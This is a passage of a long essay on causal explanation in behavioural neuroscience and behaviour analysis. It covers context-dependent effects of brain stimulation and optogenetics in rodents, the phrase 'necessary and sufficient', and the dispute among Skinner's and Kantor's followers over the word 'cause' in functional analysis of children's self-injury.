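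Nobody knows which feature of the laboratories produced the interactions. The respirator is an obvious possible cause, but the study had only one experimenter in each place and did not vary the respirator separately from everything else in Edmonton. In *Plenary Lecture* (National Research Council, 2004), Crabbe stressed that genes and environments can interact even when nobody can identify the part of the environment responsible. An experimenter can therefore have strong evidence that a background condition matters without knowing what it is or how to hold it constant.

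Crabbe and colleagues doubted that stricter standardisation would help much, and feared that a fixed set of approved tests would hide interesting interactions. They advised researchers to replicate small genetic effects in their own laboratory first, and then, if possible, to use several laboratories and several tests of the same kind of behaviour before claiming that a gene influences it.

Later work addressed the concern that results might be peculiar to one laboratory. *Genotype-environment interactions in mouse behavior* (2005) offers what its subtitle calls "a way out of the problem". One statistical remedy is to treat the laboratories in a study as a sample of all the laboratories that might have run it. A strain difference then counts as established only if it is large relative to its variation between laboratories. This test is stricter, but most readers of a mouse study want to know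 whether the result would hold in their own laboratory, and the test addresses that question.

In *Stability of inbred mouse strain differences in behavior and brain size*, Wahlsten, Bachmanov and colleagues compared recent results with experiments from decades earlier. Strain differences in alcohol preference and general activity had stayed much the same for 40 years or more. But in the raised maze used to measure anxiety, strain averages often differed sharply between laboratories, and could change even when one laboratory moved to another site at the same university.

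## The same brain stimulation, different behaviour

In the study of mice in three laboratories, some feature of the surroundings changed the effect of disabling a gene, but nobody could say which one. Brain stimulation gives experimenters more control. They can choose when to stimulate an animal's brain and what is within its reach, and they can remove an object and put it back later.

### Rats that ate, drank or gnawed

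By the 1960s many psychologists thought that the lateral hypothalamus, a small region near the base of the brain, contained separate circuits for hunger, thirst and other drives. Rats with damage there stopped eating and drinking, and rats with an electrode there ate when the current came on, even if they were full. *Electrically elicited behavior in the rat* (Chisholm, 1971) reviews the evidence that this eating resembled eating from real hunger. In experiments by Neal Miller, rats that were full but slightly thirsty left a drinking tube during stimulation and performed a response that had earlier brought them food. Rats also tolerated more quinine, which is bitter, in their milk when the current was stronger, just as they did after a longer fast.

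Elliot Valenstein, Verne Cox and Jan Kakolewski tested how closely the current was tied to one drive in *Modification of motivated behavior elicited by electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus* (1968). They put food pellets, a water bottle and a wooden wedge in a rat's cage. As Wise (1968) recounts in *Organization of Eating and Drinking Sites in the Lateral Hypothalamus*, they slowly raised the current until it reliably made the rat eat, drink or gnaw, then kept it at that level. They then removed the object the rat had used and continued the stimulation overnight. A rat that ate, for example, lost its food but kept the water and the wood. On the group's usual night schedule, the current came on for 30 seconds every five minutes for 12 hours.

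After a few nights a second behaviour appeared, such as drinking in a rat that had previously only eaten, and it became as consistent as the first. Chisholm later wrote that such a shift was always possible, whereas Valenstein's group had claimed only that it might occur. According to Wise, a rat that got its first object back was about equally likely to show either behaviour, but Urstadt and Berridge (2020), in *Optogenetic mapping of feeding and self-stimulation within the lateral hypothalamus*, write that rats that had switched from eating to drinking remained drinkers. In both accounts, the same current through the same electrode had come to produce a different behaviour.

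In *Reexamination of the role of the hypothalamus in motivation* (1970), Valenstein, Cox and Kakolewski argued that the hypothalamus is much less anatomically specific than most people assumed. They also described differences between natural hunger and the state of a rat that eats because of electrical stimulation. In their view, stimulation brings out a "prepotent" response, one already among the rat's most likely. Chisholm objected that this is circular, because the only sign that a response is prepotent is that stimulation brings it out.

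Valenstein and Cox tried to change which response was prepotent by depriving rats of food. The rats ate both during and between stimulations, but they were still as likely to become drinkers as eaters. Chisholm gave rats practice at drinking while the current was on, and this did not determine their first stimulated behaviour either. Experience clearly affected behaviour in the overnight experiments, but nobody could say which part of the experience was responsible.

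### Two systems under one electrode

Wise thought Valenstein's result had a simpler explanation. Separate eating and drinking systems, each with fixed connections, might lie so close together that the electrode excites both. For example, a rat might start to eat at 20 microamps and to drink at 30 on the first day. If the experimenter settles on 22, the rat will eat but not drink. If repeated stimulation then lowers the drinking threshold to 20, the same 22 microamps will make the rat drink as well, although neither system has changed its function.

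To test this, Wise implanted 14 rats with an electrode that he could screw deeper into the brain, 0.113 mm at a time, and measured the thresholds for eating and drinking separately. Six of the rats ate or drank during stimulation. Almost every site that produced one behaviour also produced the other. The two thresholds often started far apart, fell during the first few days and ended up nearly equal, as his explanation requires.

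The two accounts make different predictions about the first day. If Wise is right, an eater should often drink as soon as the food is removed and the current is raised, without a night of practice. Wise's early thresholds suggest that this would often happen. But even on his explanation, a given current does not have a single behavioural effect. If the eating and drinking systems are both active, something else must determine which one the rat acts on, most likely what it finds in the cage.

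Eight of Wise's 14 rats neither ate nor drank at any electrode depth, and he could not distinguish their electrode paths anatomically from those of the other six. Mackie called this kind of knowledge gappy. The current was part of a set of conditions that made some rats eat, but Wise did not know what was missing in the others.

### Choosing the cells with light

An electrode excites many kinds of cell near its tip. Gigante, Benaliouad and colleagues (2016) point out in *Optogenetic Activation of a Lateral Hypothalamic-Ventral Tegmental Drive-Reward Pathway* that it also excites fibres passing through the area, more readily than it excites the cells that begin there. Valenstein's intervention therefore changed many things at once.

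*Optogenetics* lets experimenters be more selective. They give chosen cells a gene for a light-sensitive protein, usually using a virus, then shine light on the cells through a thin optical fibre. Only cells with the protein respond directly to the light.

Wise, by now at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, was one of Gigante's co-authors. Gigante and colleagues put the protein into cells of the lateral hypothalamus in 41 rats and lit the fibres that run from there to the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain involved in reward. Thirty of the rats ate dry chow when the light came on. They sometimes picked up pieces of cardboard, but each time they moved them aside and ate a pellet. The team then tested nine of the eaters with water instead of food, at all the light settings used in the feeding tests, and none drank.

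Separate systems for eating and drinking would produce this result once experimenters could excite the eating system without the drinking system. But the evidence is limited. If 28% of such rats could drink under stimulation, a sample of nine would still contain no drinkers about one time in twenty. Gigante and colleagues also don't describe stimulating the rats overnight with only water in the cage, the procedure that had turned Valenstein's eaters into drinkers.

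Garcia, Coss and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Hypothalamic GABAergic Neurons Encode and Potentiate Sucrose's Palatability*, found a much looser connection between stimulation and behaviour in mice. They stimulated the inhibitory neurons of the lateral hypothalamus, which quiet the cells they connect to. Twelve mice with the light-sensitive protein could choose between water, a weak sugar solution and a strong one. When the light came on at set times, wherever the mouse was, the mice drank mostly the strong solution. The experimenters then turned the light on only when a mouse put its head into the water port. Just after the light came on, the mice licked about as much water as strong sugar solution, and six of the twelve preferred the water. With the light off, they ignored the water and drank only the strong solution.

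When Garcia and colleagues replaced the water with an empty spout, stimulated mice licked that too, more than ordinary mice did. But they licked less at the central port when it gave bitter quinine or a puff of air. Taste also changed how near a mouse had to be. The light made licking more likely within about 3 cm of the spout for water or the weak solution, and within about 6 cm for the strong solution.

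Gigante's rats pushed cardboard aside and never drank, while Garcia's mice drank water they didn't need and licked an empty spout. The surroundings seem to matter more for some pathways than for others. But the two experiments also differed in species, method of choosing cells and placement of the light, so we can't be sure that the pathway explains the difference.

History mattered even when experimenters chose the cells. Urstadt and Berridge put the protein into neurons in and around the lateral hypothalamus of 21 rats, and gave them chow, water and a wooden block. They then stimulated the hungry rats at intervals for two hours a day on three days, with food present, and repeated the original test:

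| Extra chow eaten with the light on, in grams | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 rats | 1.57 | 1.71 |
| Two rats whose eating increased | −1.15 | 9.75 |
| Eight others with electrodes in similar places | 3.84 | 1.38 |

(The first row is the difference between average intake with and without the light. The "electrodes" in the last row were optical fibres.)

The average effect hardly changed, but the effect on individual rats changed a lot, in opposite directions. Urstadt and Berridge chose the two rats because their eating had increased, so some of that change may be due to chance. Still, a fall in thresholds like the one Wise measured could explain why some rats came to eat more under the light, but not why others came to eat less.

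### Mice that chewed their bedding

The clearest case so far comes from the central amygdala. Lafferty, Isaac and colleagues (2025), in *An amygdalopontine pathway promotes motor programs of ingestion*, studied inhibitory neurons there whose fibres run to the pons, in the brainstem. One target in the pons, the parabrachial nucleus, helps to end meals. Earlier researchers had found that stimulating this connection made animals overeat, and had suggested that the stimulation suppressed signals of fullness.

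Lafferty and colleagues first held the mice's heads still in front of a spout that delivered liquid food. Stimulation made the mice lick for longer, even if they had eaten freely beforehand. But when the mice could move around a cage, continuous stimulation made them eat less chow. Fasted mice, which would normally eat a lot, ate almost none. Videos showed them chewing their bedding instead.

The revised study, *An amygdaloreticular pathway promotes motor programs of ingestion* (Lafferty, Wolcott and colleagues, 2026), directly tests how the mouse's position affects its response to stimulation. The experimenters removed the bedding, put a food pellet in the cage and turned on the light when the mouse was either near the pellet or away from it. Stimulation near the pellet made well-fed mice eat nearly as much as mice on restricted food. Stimulation away from it made them lick and chew the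 floor, or raise their paws to their mouths as if eating, and they did not eat the pellet.

| What the experimenters did | What was within reach | What the mice did |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | A food pellet | Ate it |
| Light on | Bare cage floor | Chewed the floor or the air |
| Light on | Bedding | Chewed the bedding and ate less chow |
| Light on | Water in a plastic dish | Drank less, licked the walls and chewed the dish |
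| Light on | A moving toy insect | Bit it and held on, after avoiding it before |
| Fibres in the pons silenced | Food | Ate about as much as usual |

The mice's behaviour also depended on their training. Mice that had learned to lick at a spout mostly licked when the light came on, and mice that had learned to grasp pellets grasped more pellets. Mice with neither kind of training tended to make other movements, such as bringing their paws to their mouths.

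Lafferty and colleagues concluded that the pathway promotes the movements of eating, which lead to overeating when food is available. Their recordings support this, because the fibres were active whenever a mouse licked, whether or not it was hungry, whatever the liquid tasted like, and even if the spout was dry.

Between 2025 and 2026, Lafferty and colleagues changed their description of the pathway, partly because they had traced where its fibres go. The neurons that send fibres to the pons also send branches to the medulla, further down the brainstem, where other circuits control the mouth. Light on the pons can therefore affect the medulla too. They also placed the light below the parabrachial nucleus, to bypass it, and still saw licking and chewing. Optogenetics had removed much of the old problem with electrodes, but stimulating a chosen cell with several branches can still have several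 effects.

### "Necessary and sufficient"

Neuroscientists often call a group of cells necessary for a behaviour if silencing or destroying the cells stops the behaviour, and sufficient if activating them produces it. They call a group that passes both tests "necessary and sufficient". In logic, the phrase means that one thing is true exactly when the other is. If activity in certain cells were necessary and sufficient for eating in this logical sense, an animal would eat whenever the cells were active and at no other time.

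Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *"Necessary and sufficient" in biology is not necessarily necessary*, argue that biologists have borrowed the phrase from logic without meeting its requirements, because the evidence for each half of the claim concerns different activity. A silencing experiment removes something the cells normally do, while an activation experiment adds a pattern of activity that may never occur in an undisturbed animal. Success in both does not show that the same natural activity is needed for the behaviour and enough to produce it.

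Damaging a brain region and stimulating it can affect different things that happen to be in the same place. The lateral hypothalamus once seemed to be a feeding centre because damage there stopped rats from eating and electrical current there made them eat. But Gigante and colleagues note that destroying only the dopamine fibres that pass through or near the region causes similar feeding deficits. The damage may therefore have stopped rats from eating largely because it cut these fibres, whereas in Gigante's experiment, shining light on cells that begin in the region was enough to make rats eat.

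Lafferty and colleagues write that stimulating these cells in mice "demonstrates sufficiency", but the mice away from the pellet received the same stimulation and didn't eat. Activating the cells was enough for eating only when food was within reach. It would be more accurate to call the stimulation sufficient for mouth movements, but even that would still depend on a working brainstem and a mouse that isn't exhausted.

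Silencing the fibres in the pons did not significantly reduce eating, so the experiment gives no evidence that they are necessary for it. The neurons themselves could still be necessary, because their branches to the medulla were still working. Lafferty and colleagues think the pathway is probably unnecessary for ordinary feeding but may matter more when an animal eats because of stress or especially tasty food. They have not yet tested this.

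Mackie's definition fits these results better. When a stimulated mouse eats a pellet, the activity of the cells is an INUS condition of its eating. The activity is not enough by itself, and the other conditions, including the pellet nearby, would not have been enough without it because the mouse was already full. Together they were sufficient on that occasion, but they are not necessary for eating in general, because a hungry mouse eats without stimulation.

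Yoshihara and Yoshihara suggest "indispensable and inducing" as a replacement, though they would rather researchers spelled out what their experiments support. The new wording helps a little, because "inducing" suggests that something can happen, whereas "sufficient" suggests that it always will, but neither word mentions the pellet.

In *Causal Circuit Explanations of Behavior*, Gomez-Marin (2017) argues more broadly that neuroscientists set out to understand behaviour but often settle for showing that it depends on some circuit, and then treat that dependence as an explanation. He thinks they also need a theory of behaviour, because without one they may choose an arbitrary measure and look for the cells that change it.

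The mice that chewed their bedding are an example of this danger. An experimenter would have concluded that the pathway suppresses appetite if they only weighed the chow, but that it increases appetite if they only counted licks at a spout. In another test, mice spent more time on the side of a box where they received stimulation, which usually suggests that they find it rewarding. The videos showed them chewing the walls and moving more slowly, so Lafferty and colleagues think the chewing simply kept them there. In each case the stimulation changed the measurement, but the measurement alone was not enough to tell what the mice were doing.

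### How stable and how specific

A causal claim can be true but hold only under limited background conditions, as with the knockout mice. Woodward (2010), in *Causation in Biology*, treats the stability of a causal relation as a matter of degree. Almost no biological relation holds under all background conditions, so it is more useful to ask which changes in those conditions it holds under and how important those changes are.

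How stable the light's effect is depends on how we describe it. If we say the light makes mice eat more chow, the effect is unstable, because moving the pellet a short distance can reverse it. The effect is much more stable if we say the light makes mice lick, chew or grasp, because this happens in hungry and full mice, with and without food, and with edible and inedible objects. It still fades with time. Stimulated mice licked less and less over 45 minutes, even when the spout delivered no food, so fullness cannot be the only reason.

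Woodward distinguishes two senses of his other graded property, *specificity*. In one sense, a cause is specific if it has few kinds of effect and the effect has few kinds of cause. By this standard, Gigante's stimulation was more specific than Lafferty's, because it led to eating food and not to drinking water or chewing cardboard.

In the other sense, a cause is specific if its many different settings lead to many different states of the effect. Woodward compares a radio's dial with its on/off switch. Both affect what we hear, but only the dial lets us choose among stations. In Lafferty's experiments, more frequent light pulses led to more licking, so the light worked rather like a volume control. Training and nearby objects had more influence than the light on *which* movement the mouse made.

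Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, quantify this second sense as the amount by which our uncertainty about the effect falls once we know how someone has set the cause. Uncertainty can be measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Consider an idealised version of the pellet experiment with a well-fed mouse. The light is on in half the trials, and in half of each kind the mouse is near the pellet. With the light on, it eats if it is near the pellet and chews the floor if it is not. With the light off, it does neither. The three outcomes have probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½, which gives 1.5 bits of uncertainty. Knowing whether the light is on reduces this to 0.5 bits on average, and knowing the mouse's position reduces it to 1 bit:

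light: 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit

position: 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bits

The light's two-thirds share depends on how often the experimenter turns the light on, so it doesn't show that the light is responsible for two thirds of the behaviour. If the light is on in every trial, its figure falls to zero and the position's rises to 1 bit, although the mouse responds to each combination exactly as before. Lewontin's objection to dividing up variance applies here too.

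### Better terms, or a wider idea of a cause

Some neuroscientists and philosophers have responded to such cases by calling for clearer terms. Barack and colleagues (2022), in *A call for more clarity around causality in neuroscience*, argue that researchers use "causality" for several different concepts and should state which one they mean. Ross and Bassett (2024), in *Causation in neuroscience*, make a similar case about "mechanism", which journals and funders often demand even though researchers use the word in different ways and rarely say which they mean.

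On the interventionist view, Lafferty's result can be stated precisely by specifying the context. Turning on the light rather than leaving it off led to eating in a well-fed mouse near a pellet, and to chewing the floor in a mouse away from the pellet. These claims are consistent, and both can be stated without the phrase "the cause of eating". If this approach is right, much of the apparent disorder should disappear once researchers state the background conditions, and a rat with the same stimulation, surroundings and training should behave in much the same way each time.

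The approach works well for the position of the pellet, but less well for Wise's eight unresponsive rats, or for the rats that Urstadt and Berridge stimulated in similar places but whose behaviour changed in opposite directions. Researchers could state every condition they knew about and still not predict what one of these rats would do. An interventionist would reply, reasonably, that some relevant condition remains unknown. Clearer language can't identify that condition, but it can keep researchers from writing as if they already knew it.

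Potter and Mitchell (2025), in *Beyond Mechanism*, think the problem is more than a matter of language. They accept that neuroscientists can now control behaviour by activating particular neurons, but argue that a full explanation must also include why activating them has that effect. They use the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between *triggering* and *structuring* causes. If someone wires a bomb to a car's ignition, turning the key is the triggering cause of the explosion. The wiring is the structuring cause, because it is why turning the key causes an explosion instead of starting the car.

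For a stimulated rat, the current or light is the trigger. The structuring causes include the connections in its brain and the experiences that shaped them. Potter and Mitchell's argument implies that two animals can respond differently to the same trigger because their histories differ. Lafferty's trained and untrained mice responded differently to the same stimulation, as did Valenstein's rats before and after their nights without the preferred object.

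If an animal's history explains so much of its behaviour, knowing that history should help predict the behaviour. Spout training does help, but other experiences have not, such as the food deprivation that Valenstein and Cox tried and Chisholm's practice at drinking. Potter and Mitchell are right that the trigger explains little by itself, but "the organisation of the animal" also explains little until someone can say which of its features matter.

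Their structuring causes also challenge interventionism less than they may seem to. Lafferty and colleagues could compare trained with untrained mice because an experimenter can give or withhold training. Training is a cause in the interventionist sense, and it interacts with the light. The disagreement is over Potter and Mitchell's further claim that cognition and the whole organism are causes in their own right, which accounts of neural parts leave out. The result from the stimulated rat doesn't settle this. Training presumably changed connections between neurons, so someone who explains behaviour entirely by neural mechanisms can accept all the results from the mice.

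Luiz Pessoa, one of Barack's co-authors, takes a more radical view in *The Entangled Brain* (2022). He argues that a brain region can belong to several networks and that its contribution depends on what the other regions are doing. On this view, the useful way to divide the brain into parts may change with the situation, so nobody can first list the parts and their functions and then add context as a separate factor.

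Lafferty's recordings give this view some support. The connection from the amygdala to the parabrachial nucleus looks like one part on an anatomical map, but when the researchers imaged its fibres individually, they found two largely separate functional groups mixed together. Of the sites that responded to licking, 88% did not respond to a tail shock, and of the sites that responded to the shock, 73% did not respond to licking.

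The same result also counts against the strongest form of the view, since the two groups were quite distinct and someone could in principle learn to stimulate one without the other. Recording the same fibres while a mouse licks, gnaws wood and grasps a pellet would help to test the view. Fibres that respond together during licking should group differently in the other two situations if context changes what the parts are, and stay in the same groups if the parts are fixed.

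## Self-injury in children and the dispute among behaviour analysts over the word "cause"

In the experiments on brain stimulation, the same light led a mouse to eat in one place and chew the floor in another. Clinicians who treat self-injury instead see similar behaviour in different circumstances. Two children may hit their heads in much the same way, but one does it mostly when adults ignore him and the other mostly when adults try to teach him something. Clinicians could not discover this difference by watching the blows alone, however closely they looked.

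Behaviour analysts are psychologists who study how behaviour depends on its surroundings and its past consequences. For more than forty years they have used a method for finding out what a particular child's self-injury depends on, but they still disagree about whether to call what they find a cause.

### Different conditions for different children

Iwata, Dorsey and colleagues (1994), in *Toward a functional analysis of self-injury*, which they first published in 1982, observed nine children and adolescents with developmental disabilities who injured themselves. Each went through short sessions, repeated many times, that differed in whether there were toys, how much an adult asked of the child and when the adult paid attention. There were four conditions:

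| Condition | What the adult does | What follows self-injury | What a high rate suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Ignores the child until self-injury occurs | Concern or disapproval | Attention maintains it |
| Demand | Gives the child learning tasks | A short break | Escape from tasks maintains it |
| Alone | Stays away | Nothing from anyone | Something about the behaviour itself maintains it |
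| Play | Offers toys and friendly attention, with few demands | Nothing in particular | None: this is the comparison |

Behaviour analysts call a consequence a *reinforcer* if it makes the behaviour it follows more frequent, and say it maintains that behaviour. A *functional analysis* is an experiment to find what reinforces a particular person's behaviour. The play condition is the control, because a child who already has toys and company, and no lessons to escape, has little to gain from self-injury.

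Six of the nine children consistently injured themselves more in one particular condition, but that condition was not the same for all six. The other three showed no such pattern. Researchers later pooled 152 functional analyses of self-injury and found similar variety. Escape from tasks or other unpleasant situations maintained the behaviour in 58 people, and attention, food or objects did so in 40. In another 39, the behaviour seemed to supply its own reinforcer, presumably a sensation. Eight people had more than one reinforcer, and the results for the remaining seven could not be interpreted.

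O'Reilly, Lang and colleagues (2009), in *A Systematic Examination of Different Parameters of Presession Exposure to Tangible Stimuli*, used a similar method with two boys with autism, whom they call Rusty and Terry. Neither boy's problem was self-injury. Rusty, who was eight and had no spoken language, screamed, and Terry, who was five, threw things. Instead of leaving the boys alone, the researchers added a condition in which a favourite item was in sight and an adult handed it over for ten seconds after each scream or throw. Rusty's items were books that played songs, and Terry's were crayons and paper. The figures are the average share of ten-second intervals in which the behaviour occurred:

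| What followed the behaviour | Rusty | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 15% | 0% |
| A break from lessons | 74% | 0% |
| The favourite item | 78% | 67% |
| Nothing (play) | 5% | 0% |

The average rate for the two boys under demands is 37%, which matches neither boy's own rate. Someone who had only the averages might recommend easier lessons for both boys, which would not reduce Terry's throwing.

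Each boy's results support a causal claim about that boy, but a slightly less exact one than they first seem to. In the play condition Terry had toys and company. In the favourite-item condition he could see crayons he did not have, and throwing something got them for him, so two things changed at once. Terry may have thrown things because throwing produced crayons, or partly because the sight of crayons out of reach upset him. Sessions in which the crayons stayed in sight and the adult never handed them over would help to separate these explanations. The attention and demand conditions have the same ambiguity, because the adult withholds attention in one and makes demands in the other, and in both the problem behaviour gets the adult to stop.

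### When the same reward stops working

A reward that maintains a behaviour in the morning may not maintain it in the afternoon. Behaviour analysts call an event a *motivating operation* if it changes how well a consequence works as a reinforcer. For example, going without food makes food a more effective reinforcer, and eating a large meal makes it less effective.

In *Establishing operations and reinforcement effects*, Vollmer and Iwata (1991) tested this with five men with developmental disabilities. The men closed a switch or placed blocks to earn music, praise or small items of food. Before sessions in which they worked for music, they spent 30 minutes either with music playing nearby or without it. They did less work for music when they had just been listening to it, although the task and the reward were the same.

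The effect did not appear in everyone, and later researchers sometimes found the reverse. O'Reilly and colleagues cite an experiment by Roantree and Kennedy in which 20 minutes of attention beforehand increased a repetitive behaviour maintained by attention. They suspected that the problem was defining deprivation and satiation by a fixed length of time. Brief access to something may make a person want more of it, and 20 minutes may be brief for one person but enough to satisfy another.

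They therefore let each boy decide when he had had enough. In one condition, Rusty kept his music book until he had dropped it three times without trying to pick it up. Terry kept his crayons until he had three times moved them to his left hand, which he did not draw with, and played with something else. This took Rusty 23 minutes on average and Terry 14. In the other two conditions, the boys had the item for only five minutes or had not had it for at least eight hours. A ten-minute session followed, in which each scream or throw again brought ten seconds with the item:

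| Before the session | Rusty | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| No access for at least eight hours | 51% | 58% |
| Five minutes with the item | 65% | 71% |
| The item until he rejected it three times | 9% | 3% |

The book followed Rusty's screams in all of these sessions, so access to the book maintains his screaming only under certain background conditions. Both boys had higher rates after five minutes with the item than after eight hours without it, so longer deprivation doesn't simply produce more screaming.

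O'Reilly and colleagues avoid the circularity that Chisholm found in talk of "prepotent" responses, because they judged satiation from the boys' behaviour before each session and used it to predict their behaviour during the session. But the boys also spent longer with an adult before the sessions that followed satiation, and may have been more tired. Because there were only two boys and satiation always took longer than five minutes, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of satiation with a book from that of spending a long time in a screened-off corner of a classroom.

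If the researchers had run Terry's functional analysis only after he had tired of his crayons, he would probably have thrown things in about 3% of intervals in one condition and none in the rest. They might have concluded that his throwing had nothing to do with his surroundings. Some unclear patterns in other studies may have a similar explanation, and a clinician who sees an unclear pattern should ask what the child had been doing before the analysis.

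### Why a clinician has to name something

Many schools respond to disruptive behaviour by sending the child out of the room. This can have opposite effects on two children whose self-injury looks alike. It may help a child whose self-injury depends on attention, because it removes the attention, but it would make self-injury worse in a child for whom it depends on escape from lessons, because the escape reinforces it.

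A functional analysis identifies something a clinician can change. If escape maintains the behaviour, a teacher can continue the lesson when it occurs, make the tasks easier, or teach the child to ask for a break. Teaching a child an acceptable way to request the same reinforcer is called functional communication training. Rusty already used a device that spoke for him, so his teachers could have taught him to request the book with it. The satiation results suggest that they could also have let him play with the book until he lost interest before any session in which he couldn't have it.

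A treatment can have several parts even when only one reinforcer has been identified. Dawson, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Treatment Assessments to Identify Treatment Components*, describe a boy who hit his head and whose self-injury supplied its own reinforcer. They gave him constant access to objects that competed with the self-injury, offered him safer ways to restrain himself, reinforced other behaviour and blocked his hands. His self-injury fell, and he spent less time in mechanical restraints. The result supports the combined treatment for this boy but does not show how much each part contributed or whether he needed them all.

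### Skinner's functional relation

Behaviour analysts accept these results but disagree about what claims they justify. The disagreement goes back to B. F. Skinner, who founded the field. According to *The Concept of Function in the Analysis of Behavior* (Fryling and Hayes, 2011), Skinner wrote in 1953 that scientists no longer used "cause" and "effect" much, because the terms had become attached to too many theories about how the universe works. He replaced "cause" with "change in an independent variable" and "effect" with "change in a dependent variable", and called the connection between them a *functional relation*.

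For Rusty, the independent variable might be his access to the book before the session, and the dependent variable the percentage of intervals with screaming. The functional relation then consists of three pairs: 51% after eight hours without the book, 65% after five minutes with it, and 9% after satiation. Stating this relation doesn't require assuming that the book exerts a force on him. Like a norm of reaction for a strain of rats, it gives an outcome for each setting of a variable without claiming what share of the outcome is due to each factor.

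But Skinner did not keep to his own replacement. In the same book he wrote of "a causal or functional analysis", as if the two words meant the same thing. Fryling and Hayes conclude that he had kept the old way of thinking under a new name. The habit persists in *Understanding Self-Restraint in Neurodevelopmental Conditions*, a recent guide for clinicians, which describes functional analysis as a process for finding the "controlling variables" of behaviour. That is hard to read as anything but a search for causes.

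They are right about the wording, but it seems to imply less than they suggest. Skinner's functional relations come from experiments in which someone changes one factor and records another, so an interventionist such as Woodward would count them as causal whatever Skinner called them. Skinner's followers can also include as many variables as they like, but in practice they risk stopping at one. They might then report that Rusty screams for his book without adding that he also screams to escape lessons, and that he hardly screams for the book after 23 minutes with it.

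### Kantor's field

The psychologist J. R. Kantor wanted a more thorough change. Verplanck writes in *Some Reflections on Kantor, Kantorians, and Kantor's Career* that Kantor brought Skinner to Indiana University in 1945 because he thought their work was compatible. The two men later drifted apart, especially after a 1970 address in which Kantor regretted the Skinnerians' obsession with pigeons, rats and apparatus and urged them to work on naturally occurring problems.

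Kantor called his system *interbehaviorism*. He held that a psychologist studies an interaction between a person and an object within a field of other factors, and that it is a mistake to pick out one of those factors as what made the event happen. He wrote the psychological event as

PE = C(k, sf, rf, hi, st, md)

For a moment in one of Rusty's sessions, after five minutes with his book, the symbols might be filled in as follows:

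| Symbol | Meaning | In Rusty's case |
|---|---|---|
| PE | The psychological event | Rusty screams at the sight of the book |
| C | The whole system of factors in interaction | Everything below, taken as one event |
| k | The uniqueness of each event | This scream, on this morning |
| sf | Stimulus function: how the object acts for this person | The book as a source of songs, not as an object of a certain size |
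| rf | Response function: what the response does in the interaction | The scream as a way of getting the book, not as a sound of a certain loudness |
| hi | History of such interactions | Earlier times when adults tried to take the book and he screamed |
| st | Setting factors: the surrounding circumstances and the person's condition | The five minutes he has just had with the book, and the classroom |
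| md | Medium of contact: what makes the interaction possible | The light by which he sees the book |

Mill also refused to single out one condition, but he called the whole set of conditions the cause and said that the effect followed from it. Kantor also dropped the idea that an effect follows from a cause. *An Introduction to Interbehaviorism* (Smith and Figueira de Melo, 2024) gives the example of someone who sees a sign for palm reading and speaks the words aloud. On this account, neither the printed words nor the whole field causes the speaking. Seeing the words and speaking them are parts of a single event. The past belongs to the field only so far as it is present in how things act for the person now. If a friend once talked about palm reading, the sign may bring the friend to mind, and an interbehaviorist describes this as something the sign does today.

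A clinician could use Kantor's factors as a checklist. Moore, in *Conceptual Contributions of Kantor's Interbehavioral Psychology*, lists what a psychologist needs to know about any stretch of behaviour: the person's history, the medium, the role the object plays in the person's life, what the response achieves and the general background. A standard functional analysis varies only some of these and not, for example, the child's physical health. *Behaviours that Challenge in SATB2-associated Syndrome* found that people with this rare genetic condition who injured themselves had more health problems and more signs of acid reflux than those who didn't. This is a correlation, and the two groups also differed in anxiety, overactivity and repetitive behaviour, so reflux may not explain the self-injury. Still, a clinician who uses Kantor's list is more likely to have a doctor examine the child before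 changing the child's lessons.

However, Kantor's followers give all the factors equal standing, so a clinician can't use the checklist alone to decide where to begin. The light in the room is on the list along with the five minutes with the book. Rusty could not have seen his book in the dark, but no clinician would begin with the lighting. Choosing where to begin requires comparing the effects of changing different factors, as Skinner's followers do in their experiments.

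### Could the field be wrong?

If Rusty had screamed in 90% of intervals after satiation instead of 9%, O'Reilly and colleagues would have had to give up their explanation. Kantor's equation would fit either result, because both would be psychological events with a history, a setting and a medium. The equation also has no rule for combining its six factors, so nobody can calculate the sixth from the other five.

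An interbehaviorist can reply that the equation was meant to specify what a complete description should include, not to serve as a hypothesis, and that people should judge it by whether it is coherent and useful. This is fair, and many good scientific frameworks can't be refuted by a single experiment either. But the evidence for any particular claim about Rusty then has to come from somewhere else. Moore writes that psychologists can make less probabilistic statements as they identify the factors in a field more precisely, and that claim, at least, can be tested. Knowing what Rusty did before the session improves predictions of how much he will scream, while knowing the colour of the classroom walls presumably does not. An account that treats all participants as equals needs some way to find out which ones improve prediction.

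Kantor published only one experimental study, according to Moore, and Verplanck describes his rejection of analyses that vary one or a few factors and hold the others constant. But his followers Fryling and Hayes say that researchers who adopted his approach would still change one aspect of the field and measure another, and would only stop attributing the result to one factor. Verplanck also observes that Kantor's setting factors are "creeping in" among Skinnerians under the name of establishing operations, the older term for motivating operations that increase a reinforcer's effect. If so, much of what Kantor wanted has already become standard practice through experiments that changed one thing at a time.

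### What "function" means

Fryling and Hayes, who follow Kantor, object that behaviour analysts use "function" in at least three ways. It can mean a cause, as when a clinician claims to have found "the function" of a child's self-injury. It can mean a purpose or use, as in functional communication training, where the new behaviour is supposed to serve the same purpose as the old one. It can also mean the role of a stimulus, and behaviour analysts treat some roles as more powerful than others. For example, they say that a reinforcer strengthens behaviour but that other stimuli merely "set the occasion" for it.

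Confusing cause with purpose can do harm. People who read that attention maintains a boy's head-banging easily come to believe that he does it to get attention, and then that he is being manipulative. The experiment showed only that he banged his head more often when attention followed, and gave no evidence about what he intended.

Fryling and Hayes separate two kinds of relation. In a *dependency relation*, such as a causal relation, the response depends on the stimulus but not the other way round. In a *functional relation* in their strict sense, each depends on the other, as x and y do on a straight line, and neither is the cause. They accept dependency relations as tools for prediction and control, and they credit functional analysis with transforming treatment, but they object to treating a tool for investigation as a description of what happens.

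The comparison with mathematics is too weak to support the argument. On a sloping line, you can work out x from y as well as y from x, but most functions can't be reversed like that. If y = x² and y is 4, x could be 2 or −2. The boys' results are more like this, since a high rate of screaming could follow either eight hours without the book or five minutes with it.

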